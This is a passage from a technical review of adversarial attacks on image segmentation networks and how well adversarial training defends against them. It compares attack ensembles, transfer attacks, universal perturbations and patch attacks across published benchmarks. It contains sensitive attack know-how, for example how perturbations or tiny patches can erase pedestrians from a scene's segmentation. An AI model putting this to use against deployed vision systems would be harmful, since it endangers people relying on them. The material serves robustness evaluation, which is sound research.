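- PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos are their own. Both take 200 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each step to the history of the gradient, and clip the result to the limit. PAdam-CE raises the cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels.
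- Four attacks come from the 2023 preprint version of SEA, which had four losses where the published version has three. Two of them are the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses. The others use SegPGD's weighting and a "masked spherical" loss, which rescales the logits to a fixed length before lowering the correct one.
- The remaining four look for the smallest perturbation that does a given amount of damage, such as 99% of pixels wrong. They are ALMAProx, PDPGD and two settings of DAG, the attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2017. If the perturbation exceeds the limit, the evaluation scales it down.

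For each image, the evaluation keeps the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy or the lowest mIoU. It selects attacks this way even for pooled mIoU instead of using a greedy search, which could probably lower those figures a little.

The table shows pixel accuracy on clean images and then under the ensemble, at a limit of 0.03, or just under 8/255.

| Training | PSPNet, VOC | DeepLabv3, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes |
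|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.9 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 |
| PGD, half-clean | 91.2 / 0.5 | 89.8 / 0.0 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half-clean | 88.2 / 0.2 | 88.2 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 |
| PGD, fully adversarial | 79.3 / 39.3 | 80.1 / 46.2 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 84.7 / 48.4 |
| SegPGD, fully adversarial | 79.1 / 46.2 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 84.0 / 68.8 |

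All twelve half-clean networks ended up with scores of about zero. Half-clean training improved robustness, but too little to matter. Halmosi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that ruins an image. Normal networks withstood perturbations up to about 0.25/255, and networks trained with DDC-AT or half-clean SegPGD withstood up to about 0.5/255. Both limits are smaller than a single step of an ordinary digital colour value.

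Gu and colleagues had not released their SegPGD networks, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the published code, apparently using three attack steps. The seven-step networks, which scored best in the original paper, have therefore not been tested this way. It would be surprising if four more steps made them robust, given how completely the others failed.

Differences in scoring do not explain the collapse either. Xu, Gu and their colleagues attacked overlapping tiles of each image and averaged the predictions where the tiles overlapped. For clean images, they also included the prediction for the mirror image in the average. Both practices raise the scores, which is why published clean scores for the same DDC-AT network differ. Halmosi and colleagues omitted both practices but could reproduce the published values when they restored them.

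The fully adversarial networks do resist the ensemble, but they lose a lot of clean accuracy. Their accuracy under attack on PASCAL VOC is also less impressive than it looks, because labelling every pixel background would score 74% there under any attack. The two fully adversarial PSPNets score 39% and 46%, and only 8% and 9% on object pixels. The robust UPerNet scores about 72%, also below 74%, but it labels 53% of object pixels correctly, and its pooled mIoU of 33% is far higher than an all-background map would get.

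Song and colleagues found that SegPGD was usually a worse training attack than PGD, but they tested with 20 steps of PGD and included clean images in training. In these results, with fully adversarial batches and the ten-attack test, SegPGD training did better than PGD training on both datasets and both designs, by 18 to 20 points of accuracy on Cityscapes. Pooled mIoU on Cityscapes rose much less, from about 16% to between 20% and 21%, so most of the extra correct pixels probably belong to common classes such as road. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but a gap of at least 18 points on both designs is unlikely to be due to chance.

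### How the choice of attack decides the verdict

Halmosi and colleagues report separate results for each of the ten attacks for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes. The scores are image-wise mIoU, which averages over images instead of pooling their pixels.

| Attack | Normal | DDC-AT | PGD, half-clean | PGD, fully adversarial | SegPGD, fully adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 48.28 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
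| DAG, step size 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 | 35.25 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 | 13.24 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 9.88 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| SegPGD weighting | 1.73 | 2.81 | 1.20 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
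| Masked spherical | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| Worst for each image | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

DDC-AT's apparent robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Under DAG with the smaller step size, DDC-AT loses less than a tenth of its score, while the normal network loses nine tenths. Tripling the step size cuts DDC-AT's score to 20.80, PAdam-Cos cuts it to 0.64, and choosing the most damaging attack for each image cuts it to 0.02.

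ALMAProx is misleading in a different way, because it does well against DDC-AT and the normal network but barely affects the two fully adversarial ones. Relying on it would roughly double the apparent robustness of the network trained on PGD. Croce and colleagues saw the same weakness on PASCAL VOC, where they allowed perturbations of up to 32/255 and counted an image as broken once 99% of its pixels were misclassified. On their robust UPerNet, ALMAProx failed on 77% of 160 images in 500 steps, while an attack with the masked loss broke every image in 300.

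No attack is the strongest for every network. PAdam-Cos is best against the normal network and the DDC-AT network. The Jensen-Shannon loss is best against fully adversarial PGD training, and PAdam-CE is best against fully adversarial SegPGD training. The best attack also varies from image to image. On the robust UPerNet, the Jensen-Shannon attack did the most damage on 46% of the images, SegPGD's weighting on 25% and the masked loss on 15%. On a normal PSPNet, one of the two PAdam attacks was best on 82% of the images.

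*SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the broadest survey of segmentation networks, used a much lighter test. It ran PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each on 76 networks, most of them without adversarial training, and kept the lowest mIoU. At 8/255, almost all the scores were too close to zero to show how robustness relates to clean performance. Larger networks were not always more robust, as Mask2Former held up better than InternImage, which has far more parameters.

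If a 20-step attack succeeds, that is enough to show that a network is not robust. The benchmark stops at 20 steps because earlier work found that number sufficient, particularly for comparing networks. It is doubtful that 20 steps are enough for adversarially trained networks. On Cityscapes, half-clean training ranked above fully adversarial training even under 120 steps of PGD.

### Small objects

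Because pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU give large objects most of the weight, Halmosi and colleagues also report image-wise mIoU:

image-wise mIoU = (1/N) Σₙ (1/Cₙ) Σ_c TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn)

Here N is the number of images, and TP_cn, FP_cn and FN_cn count the true positives, false positives and false negatives for class c in image n. Cₙ is the number of classes that appear in image n. The published formula divides by the number of classes in the dataset, but a class missing from both the labels and the prediction would give 0/0. A clean score of 74% on images that contain only a few of the 21 classes implies that the calculation omits the missing classes. In the two-image example, erasing the four-pixel pedestrian leaves a pooled mIoU of 0.94 but an image-wise mIoU of (0.48 + 1)/2, or 0.74.

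The scores differ sharply on the two robust UPerNets that Croce and colleagues released, which have backbones of different sizes. The attacked scores are for all ten attacks.

| Score (%) | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, attacked | ConvNeXt-S, clean | ConvNeXt-S, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 | 71.84 | 93.10 | 70.57 |
| Pixel accuracy, objects only | 86.39 | 52.99 | 88.53 | 55.50 |
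| Pooled mIoU | 72.09 | 32.79 | 73.53 | 32.66 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 | 13.20 | 75.11 | 12.89 |

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that these networks have a size bias, meaning that under attack they preserve large objects but lose small ones. In their two example photographs of birds, the attacks remove the small birds from the segmentation completely but leave much of the large bird. The training loss gives some reason to expect this, since it averages over pixels and a small object contributes few of them.

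The bias is plausible, but the drop from 74% to 13% is poor evidence of its size. In the supplementary results of Halmosi and colleagues, the weakest attacks on the smaller UPerNet left pixel accuracy at 92.4% and pooled mIoU at 69.1%, both close to the clean scores, yet supposedly cut image-wise mIoU from 74.1% to 20.0%. Lost objects cannot explain that drop, because if an attack erased the only object in an image and left the background intact, the image would still score nearly 50% when the object is small.

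One possible explanation is that the attacks make the network label a few scattered pixels as other classes. Suppose the background has an IoU of 0.95 and a bird 0.85, for an mIoU of 0.90. If the network also labels one pixel each as cat, sofa and train, those three classes enter the average with an IoU of zero, and the score falls to 0.36. The clean and attacked scores may also have been calculated slightly differently. In either case, image-wise mIoU reflects more than the loss of small objects. A direct test of that loss would compare accuracy on small and large objects under attack, but Halmosi and colleagues do not report one.

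### How close the bounds are to the truth

Separate evaluations of the robust UPerNet on PASCAL VOC found similar pixel accuracy under attack. SEA left 71.7% of pixels correct at 8/255 and the ten attacks left 71.8%, although the two groups resized the images differently and used slightly different limits. The attack that Matyasko and colleagues published in 2026 left 72.8% on its own. The pooled mIoU results agree less closely, at 34.6% under SEA and 32.8% under the ten attacks. The agreement on accuracy suggests that more attacks of this kind would not lower the upper bound on robust accuracy much, but it cannot rule out a perturbation that all of them miss.

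All these attacks follow gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients useless, deliberately or by accident, might defeat every one of them and still be easy to fool. Evaluations of image classifiers guard against this with a black-box attack, which tries changes to the image using only the network's outputs. Neither SEA nor the ten-attack set includes one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may therefore overestimate robustness for defences that mask gradients, but add that masking is typically not a problem after adversarial training. That may not hold for half-clean training, a form of adversarial training in which Halmosi and Jelasity suspected disrupted gradients.

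Transfer attacks offer a partial check, because if a network's own gradients were useless, perturbations computed on a similar network should do more damage than a white-box attack. Croce and colleagues tried this on the robust Segmenter for ADE20K, which correctly labels 69.1% of pixels in clean images. At 12/255, perturbations from a normally trained Segmenter reduced this to 68.3%, and perturbations from an adversarially trained one with a clean start reduced it to 57.4%. The white-box attack reduced it to 8.9%, so this network's gradients still lead to damaging perturbations. A black-box attack would be a more general test, but it would have to change the labels of more than 100,000 pixels without using gradients, and Croce and colleagues left designing one to future work.

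## Training on one attack and testing on others

If adversarial training protected a network against every perturbation within the limit, a network trained on PGD would resist SegPGD or CosPGD as well as it resists PGD. Researchers can check this with a cross-attack table, which has one row for each training attack and one column for each test attack, with every attack held to the same limit.

1. Train several copies of a network that differ only in the training attack. The starting weights, share of clean images, limit and number of steps stay the same.
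2. Add a row for a normally trained network and a column for clean images.
3. Run every test attack on every network, with enough steps that more would barely lower the score. For a white-box table, the tester computes new perturbations for each cell. For a transfer table, the tester computes them once per test attack on a separate network, the surrogate, and shows the same images to every network.

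Each column ranks the networks against one attack. Each row shows whether a network scores higher against the attack it was trained on than against others, and the lowest score in the row is the best available upper bound on its robustness. The table also needs a column for clean images because a network that segments them poorly will score poorly under attack too, even if the attack has little effect on it.

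Halmosi and colleagues tested DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes against ten attacks, and their results include a small white-box table of this kind. Each of the two fully adversarial networks did better against the loss used in its own training. The one trained on plain PGD scored about three points higher under cross-entropy than under SegPGD's weighting, and the one trained on SegPGD scored about two points higher under SegPGD's weighting than under cross-entropy. The SegPGD network scored higher than the PGD network under both losses.

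This adaptation to the training attack can also be negligible. The robust UPerNet for PASCAL VOC was trained only on PGD with cross-entropy, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. When Matyasko and colleagues attacked it at that limit for 300 steps, its mIoU was 65.5% with cross-entropy and between 64.7% and 65.8% with five other losses.

### An attack on intermediate features

A transfer table depends on attacks that still work on networks other than the surrogate. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) designed one that ignores the labels and disturbs the features in the middle of the surrogate's backbone. They reason that a network gives similar features to similar objects, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, and uses that similarity to label them. Attacks on the output leave much of this similarity intact in other networks.

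FSPGD combines two losses, both built on cosine similarity:

L_ex = (1/N) Σᵢ cos( f_x(i), f_a(i) )

L_in = (1/2K) Σ cos( f_a(p), f_a(q) ), summing over similar pairs p, q

Here f_x(i) is the list of features at location i in the clean image, f_a(i) is the same for the attacked image, and N is the number of locations. Two locations form a similar pair if the cosine between their clean features is above 0.5, meaning an angle of less than 60 degrees, and K is the number of such pairs. At step t of T, the attack lowers

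L = (t/T) · L_ex + (1 − t/T) · L_in

The early steps therefore mostly make the two wheels look different from each other, and the later ones mostly move every location away from its clean features. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient of L, which would raise the similarity, but the description makes clear that the attack is meant to lower it.) Each step changes a colour value by 2/255, and the total change is limited to 8/255.

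The next table gives the mIoU of normally trained PASCAL VOC networks under attacks computed on a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. DI is an older method for classifiers that makes perturbations transfer better by varying the input image during the attack.

| Attack | On the surrogate itself | On PSPNet, ResNet-50 | On FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 80.2 | 59.8 |
| PGD | 10.1 | 55.4 | 47.3 |
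| SegPGD | 7.3 | 53.6 | 46.3 |
| CosPGD | 2.9 | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| DI | 7.2 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| FSPGD | 3.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

CosPGD does the most damage to the surrogate and the least to the other PSPNet, so white-box strength poorly predicts transfer. Transfer also depends heavily on which layer is attacked. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, attacking the last block of the backbone cut the surrogate's mIoU to 1.9% but left a ResNet-101 PSPNet at 69.9%. Attacking a middle block left the surrogate at 3.4% and the ResNet-101 PSPNet at 22.3%.

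In Park and colleagues' experiments, disrupting relationships between objects played a small role in the attack's success, although they credit the success largely to that disruption. Against the same ResNet-101 PSPNet, the attack left an mIoU of 24.8% with L_ex alone, 61.0% with L_in alone, and 22.2% with the full schedule. CIRA+ had also targeted the backbone's features in 2023, which contradicts their claim that theirs is the first attack on a segmentation network's intermediate features.

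### Training on FSPGD

Park and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 PSPNet on different attacks and tested each version with perturbations transferred from the ResNet-101 PSPNet. The table below swaps the rows and columns of theirs, so that training attacks are in rows and test attacks in columns, and adds the normally trained network.

| Training attack | mIoU under transferred PGD | mIoU under transferred FSPGD |
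|---|---|---|
| None | 55.39 | 12.57 |
| PGD | 39.68 | 23.89 |
| FSPGD | 55.35 | 53.06 |

Under transferred PGD, the undefended network does as well as the one trained on FSPGD and almost 16 points better than the one trained on PGD. Training on PGD probably didn't make the network more vulnerable to PGD. More likely, the PGD-trained network lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, in which case the attack itself may have lowered its accuracy only a little. The FSPGD-trained network's higher score therefore may not mean that FSPGD is the better training attack for a defender who expects PGD.

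Clean scores for the two trained networks would settle this, but they are missing. Large losses in clean accuracy do occur. Halmosi and colleagues' PSPNet had a clean mIoU of only 24.3% on this dataset after fully adversarial PGD training. Park and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 PSPNet trained by the half-clean method that Xu and colleagues called standard adversarial training. It kept 69.25% under transferred PGD, about 30 points more than the PGD-trained network in the table, although both were trained on much the same attack. Other details of training can evidently matter more here than the choice between PGD and FSPGD.

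Comparing two scores from the same row removes most of this problem, because both come from the same network and so share the same clean accuracy. The PGD-trained network scores 15.8 points (40%) lower under FSPGD than under PGD, while the FSPGD-trained network scores 2.3 points (4%) lower. The undefended network's score falls by 77%. Training on PGD therefore gave some protection against FSPGD, and training on FSPGD gave much more. Testing the claim that training on FSPGD also protects better against PGD would require the missing clean scores.

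### EroSeg and RP-PGD as training attacks

Two other attacks also have white-box comparisons. EroSeg spreads from uncertain pixels to confident ones, and RP-PGD treats pixels according to their history during the attack. Song and colleagues retrained networks on EroSeg and four other attacks, and Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared RP-PGD with three others. Both groups trained DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC with seven attack steps, at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 0.03. The table gives mIoU on clean images and under PGD with different numbers of steps.

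| Training attack | EroSeg study, clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | RP-PGD study, clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 77.4 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 | 73.5 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| SegPGD | 67.9 | 36.9 | 24.6 | 74.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
| CosPGD | 66.1 | 37.2 | 25.1 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 20.3 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 | 39.1 | 26.0 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 28.1 |
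| EroSeg | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 | – | – | – | – |

Among the networks trained on attacks, the one trained on EroSeg has the best score in every column where it appears. Its lead over the PGD-trained network is 5.7 points on clean images but only 1.5 points under 20 steps of PGD. The PGD-trained network keeps slightly more of its clean score under that attack (38.2% against 37.2%), so the EroSeg network's lead under attack may come from its higher clean accuracy. A defender would still prefer the EroSeg network, since it scores higher with and without an attack.

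RP-PGD training does much better in the study that introduced it, by Zhang and colleagues, than in the later one by Song and colleagues. Under a 20-step attack, its lead over PGD training is 11.2 points in the first study and 0.9 points in the second. Clean accuracy can't explain the larger lead, because the four attack-trained networks in that study have clean scores within two points of each other. Zhang and colleagues averaged seven runs of each experiment, so chance is an unlikely cause, and Song and colleagues had a competing attack to promote. Still, the advantage probably depends on details of the training, since it nearly disappeared when another group retrained the networks.

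The two studies also found opposite effects from adding training steps when the test attack is CW, which Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. Going from three to seven steps of PGD in training lowered DeepLabv3's mIoU under CW from 57.1% to 48.5% in the RP-PGD study and raised it from 50.2% to 52.6% in the EroSeg study. The studies differ in the same way for the other training attacks. The CW tests probably had different settings, so columns with the same heading in two papers may not report the same test.

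Neither half of the table is a complete cross-attack comparison, because every test column uses a version of PGD. Zhang and colleagues report that their networks were also the most robust under SegPGD and RP-PGD. Song and colleagues tested their trained networks only with PGD and CW, so it is unknown how the EroSeg-trained network performs against RP-PGD, or even against EroSeg.

### A test attack that stopped too early

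The EroSeg-trained network's score falls from 39.88% after 10 attack steps to 26.59% after 20, and the other four trained networks also lose 12 or 13 points. With scores still falling this much, the attack has not converged, and more steps would almost certainly lower all five scores further.

The step size may be the reason. Song and colleagues list a setting α = 0.001 without defining it, and in PGD that symbol normally stands for the step size. If the test attack used this value, a colour value could move at most

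20 × 0.001 = 0.020

from its starting point in 20 steps, or 5.1/255. Reaching the stated limit of 8/255 from the clean image would take 32 steps. A random start would put some values closer to the limit, but the paper doesn't mention one. The 10-step column would then really be a test at about 2.6/255, and much of the drop between the columns would come from the larger perturbation. If the training attacks used the same step size, their seven steps covered only 1.8/255.

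The other study's results are consistent with this suspicion. With a step size of 0.01, its attack can reach the limit of 0.03 in three steps, and its PGD-trained network lost only 5 points between 10 and 20 steps and another 2 by step 100. This doesn't prove what α meant in the EroSeg tests, but whatever the cause, the 20-step scores should not be quoted as robustness at 8/255.

### Transfer attacks on defended networks

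Transfer tests make defences look far more robust than white-box tests do. In Park and colleagues' tests, DDC-AT, the half-clean method with temporary branches, kept an mIoU of 66.13% under transferred FSPGD, 13 points more than the network trained on FSPGD itself. But when Matyasko and colleagues ran six white-box attacks on a DDC-AT PSPNet for PASCAL VOC, its mIoU fell from 76.9% to between 33.1% and 36.8% at a limit of only 0.25/255. These attacks did more damage than the best transfer attack did at 8/255, a limit 32 times as large. At 1/255, they reduced the mIoU to between 1.1% and 8.3%.

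The high score still indicates that DDC-AT would suffer limited damage from an attacker who can't obtain the defended network and instead computes perturbations on an ordinary network with a different backbone. If the attacker has downloaded or stolen the weights, far smaller perturbations could ruin its output.

A third attacker, between these two, lacks the weights but guesses that the defender used adversarial training, and so trains a surrogate the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by computing perturbations in 100 steps on a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD, then applying them to DeepLabv3 networks trained by various methods. The table gives mIoU on PASCAL VOC, with white-box PGD for comparison.

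| DeepLabv3 training | White-box PGD, 100 steps | Transferred SegPGD | Transferred RP-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 18.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 16.9 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 18.2 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| CosPGD, 3 steps | 18.0 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| RP-PGD, 3 steps | 22.8 | 17.8 | 15.1 |

In every row, the transferred perturbations did more damage than PGD did with full access to the network. White-box PGD therefore overstated the robustness of all five networks. Its cross-entropy loss may be too weak, or the networks' gradients may be misleading. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no white-box SegPGD or RP-PGD column.

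DDC-AT's mIoU is 66% in one transfer test and 9% to 12% in the other. The surrogate's training probably explains much of the difference, although the target designs also differ, and Zhang and colleagues' PSPNet and DeepLabv3 both have ResNet-50 backbones, which makes transfer easier. The robust Segmenter that Croce and colleagues tested likewise lost far more accuracy to perturbations from an adversarially trained surrogate than from a normally trained one. A transfer test of a defended network should therefore include at least one surrogate with a similar defence, since a determined attacker could readily train one.

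Better transfer attacks can also do considerable damage from ordinary surrogates. At each step of computing the perturbation, *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into 16 cells and blacks out most of it, keeping only a random patch of each cell. It does this five times and combines the gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on how the surrogate uses the whole scene. On a normally trained DeepLabv3+, which scores 75.6% mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images, SegTrans reduced the score to between 13% and 18%, depending on the surrogate, while PGD reduced it to between 37% and 39%. After adversarial training on FGSM or SegPGD, the network still scored below 40% under SegTrans. The paper calls this a slight weakening of the attack, although a score near 40% would be more than double that of the undefended network.

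Part of SegTrans's advantage over PGD may come from the size of its perturbations. Both attacks had a limit of 8/255, but the paper also reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 · log₁₀(255/r) for a root-mean-square change of r on the 0-to-255 scale. The ratios of about 37.7 decibels for PGD and 30.6 for SegTrans correspond to changes of 3.3 and 7.5, so PGD typically used less than half of the change it was allowed. MI-FGSM, an older attack with momentum, made changes of about 6.2 and lowered mIoU by about 50 points, compared with 36 to 39 for PGD and 58 to 63 for SegTrans. A fair comparison would give every attack enough steps, and large enough steps, to use the full limit.

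## Testing larger perturbations, other norms and patches

Croce and colleagues trained their robust networks on perturbations of at most 4/255, then attacked them with the SEA ensemble at one, two and three times that limit. The table gives pixel accuracy on the left and mIoU on the right for networks with a robust backbone, trained with five attack steps.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | mIoU, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
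|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 90.6 | 81.5 | 50.6 | 12.9 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 70.5 | 55.5 | 26.4 | 3.1 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 69.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Robustness extends only a little past the training limit. The UPerNet for PASCAL VOC loses 4 points of accuracy between clean images and 4/255, another 17 by 8/255 and another 44 by 12/255. Its mIoU falls sooner, losing more than half of its clean value by 8/255. At 12/255 it is 5.5%, barely above the 3.5% that an all-background map would score. On ADE20K, the same design's accuracy halves between 4/255 and 8/255.

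The min-max objective covers only perturbations inside the set, so any robustness outside it is a by-product. Because a network's logits change continuously with the image, a pixel that is still classified correctly by a wide margin at 4/255 takes a larger perturbation to flip. The earlier linear example had a single pixel with one margin, so the attack failed at 8/255 and succeeded at 9/255. Scores on real images decline gradually because their many pixels have different margins.

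Two networks can be equally robust at the training limit and still differ greatly beyond it. For PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues trained one UPerNet with two attack steps from a robust backbone and another with five steps from a clean one. Both labelled 86.7% of pixels correctly at the training limit of 4/255. At 8/255 the two-step network labelled 50.2% correctly and the five-step network 65.3%, and at 12/255 the figures were 9.3% and 22.0%. The more thorough search for attacks during training probably left wider margins, although the different backbones may also have contributed. Longer training did not bring a similar gain on ADE20K, where a UPerNet started from a robust backbone had 30.6% accuracy at 8/255 after 32 epochs and 26.4% after 128. Its accuracy at 4/255 hardly changed.

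### Other norms

A larger ℓ∞ limit allows bigger changes of the same kind, because it still applies to each colour value separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, so an attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, an attacker can change every value by about 4.6/255, which is well within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or change 100 values by 0.1 each (about 25/255), which is far outside it. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids.

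The clearest evidence of how this affects a trained network comes from image classification, not segmentation. Nie and colleagues reproduce 2021 results from Laidlaw and others, who trained a separate version of the same classifier on each of three attacks and tested every version on all three. The third attack, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

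| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, limit 1 | StAdv, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

Each classifier scores about 50% against the attack it was trained on, so all three attacks are about equally hard for a network trained against them. The low scores elsewhere in the table therefore come from testing classifiers on attacks they weren't trained on. Training on ℓ2 changes also protects fairly well against ℓ∞ changes, but protection in the other direction is much weaker. Neither kind of training protects much against shifted pixels, and training on shifted pixels gives no protection against recolouring. Nie and colleagues use these results to argue for purification, which cleans the image before classification.

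There is little direct evidence for segmentation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested networks, most of them undefended, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The networks were slightly more robust to the ℓ2 attacks, and those with higher clean scores also tended to do better under ℓ2 attack. SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones kept some robustness to ℓ2 attacks but none to ℓ∞ attacks.

A comparison between norms depends on the size of each limit, and an ℓ2 limit must account for image size. Changing every value of a 1024 × 512 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 39. An ℓ2 limit of 1, which is demanding on CIFAR-10, would be very small for an image of this size. The classification results make it likely that a segmentation network trained on ℓ∞ changes would also lose robustness under ℓ2 attacks, but they don't show how much.

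### Universal patterns

A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every image. It already belongs to the usual perturbation set if it stays within 8/255. It should also be a weaker attack than a perturbation computed for each image, so training on image-specific perturbations should protect against it.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) tested this on Cityscapes, two years before DDC-AT. It fine-tuned a normally trained FCN-8, an early fully convolutional network, in two ways. One version used ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The other used shared adversarial training.

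1. The training program divides each batch into groups of images. On Cityscapes, a group was the whole batch of five.
2. At each attack step it combines the gradients of all the images in a group and computes one perturbation for them.
3. It clips this perturbation to the limit, here 30, and adds it to every image in the group.
4. After five attack steps, it updates the weights in the usual way.

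This takes essentially the same computation as ordinary adversarial training. The two settings were chosen so that both networks had a clean IoU of about 45%, compared with 49.3% before fine-tuning. The table gives the smallest limit at which an attack succeeded, so higher is better. A "false scene" attack succeeded if at least 95% of pixels matched a street scene chosen in advance, and an untargeted attack succeeded if at least 95% were wrong.

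| Training | Image-specific, false scene | Universal, false scene | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared adversarial, limit 30 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training roughly tripled the size of the universal pattern needed to fool the network, although the network had trained only on image-specific perturbations. Shared training protected even better against universal patterns but gave about half as much protection as ordinary training against image-specific perturbations, even though it allowed much larger perturbations during training.

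The paper's explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can both add features of the false scene and erase features of the real one, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal pattern can only add features, because the attacker designs it without knowing the image. Metzen and colleagues had already observed that their universal patterns locally resembled the target scene. A network trained on shared patterns learns to ignore added features but is rarely trained on images with erased edges.

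The sizes in the table are upper bounds, and the true values are probably lower. The attacks used at most 200 steps of PGD, and the universal patterns were tested on only 16 images. The training loss for both networks also included clean images, and later tests with stronger attacks showed that training on half clean images left networks with almost no robustness. The reversal between the two columns of false-scene results is more informative than the exact figures.

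### Deleting one class

An attacker who wants to hide pedestrians may not care about the rest of the scene. If the perturbation stays within the limit, it is already in the set of perturbations the defender assumes, but small pedestrians may still be poorly protected, given the size bias that Halmosi and colleagues reported.

The evidence from targeted attacks on robust networks consists mostly of illustrative examples. In one from Croce and colleagues, an attack at 2/255 tries to make the network label everything in an ADE20K photograph as grass or sky. The attack changes a normal network's whole segmentation map but barely affects their robust UPerNet. But 2/255 is only half the perturbation limit used in training, and relabeling a whole scene as grass is a much larger task than removing one person from the map.

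Experiments that remove objects have used networks without adversarial training. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) made networks label cars and pedestrians as the nearest background class. Their attack uses two masks, one marking the pixels it may change and the other the pixels whose labels it should change. Keeping the masks apart let them perturb a building or the road while leaving the pedestrian's pixels untouched. The loss also favours preserving the labels everywhere else. Few experiments have tested how well adversarial training protects against such deletions.

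### How a patch affects the rest of the image

Nakka and Salzmann still limited the size of each colour change. A patch attack removes that limit inside a small region and forbids changes outside it:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is the patch, M is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch may contain any valid colours, so its area, rather than ε, limits the attack.

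Even a tiny patch can cause many labeling errors. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) changed the labels of 7,461 pixels in DeepLabv3's output by putting a 2 × 2 patch on the headlamp of a parked car in a Cityscapes image. In another example, a patch removed a pedestrian completely from the segmentation. They also printed a patch that made a network label a real cylinder as a cube, although that scene contained only simple shapes.

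They argue that a patch of limited size cannot produce every possible output map, because a network can divide its inputs into only a limited number of linear pieces. A direct count leads to the same conclusion for the headlamp. A 2 × 2 patch has 12 colour values with 256 settings each, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ patches, while the number of ways to label 7,461 pixels with 19 classes has 9,541 digits. This limit offers a defender little protection, since an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian needs only one suitable map.

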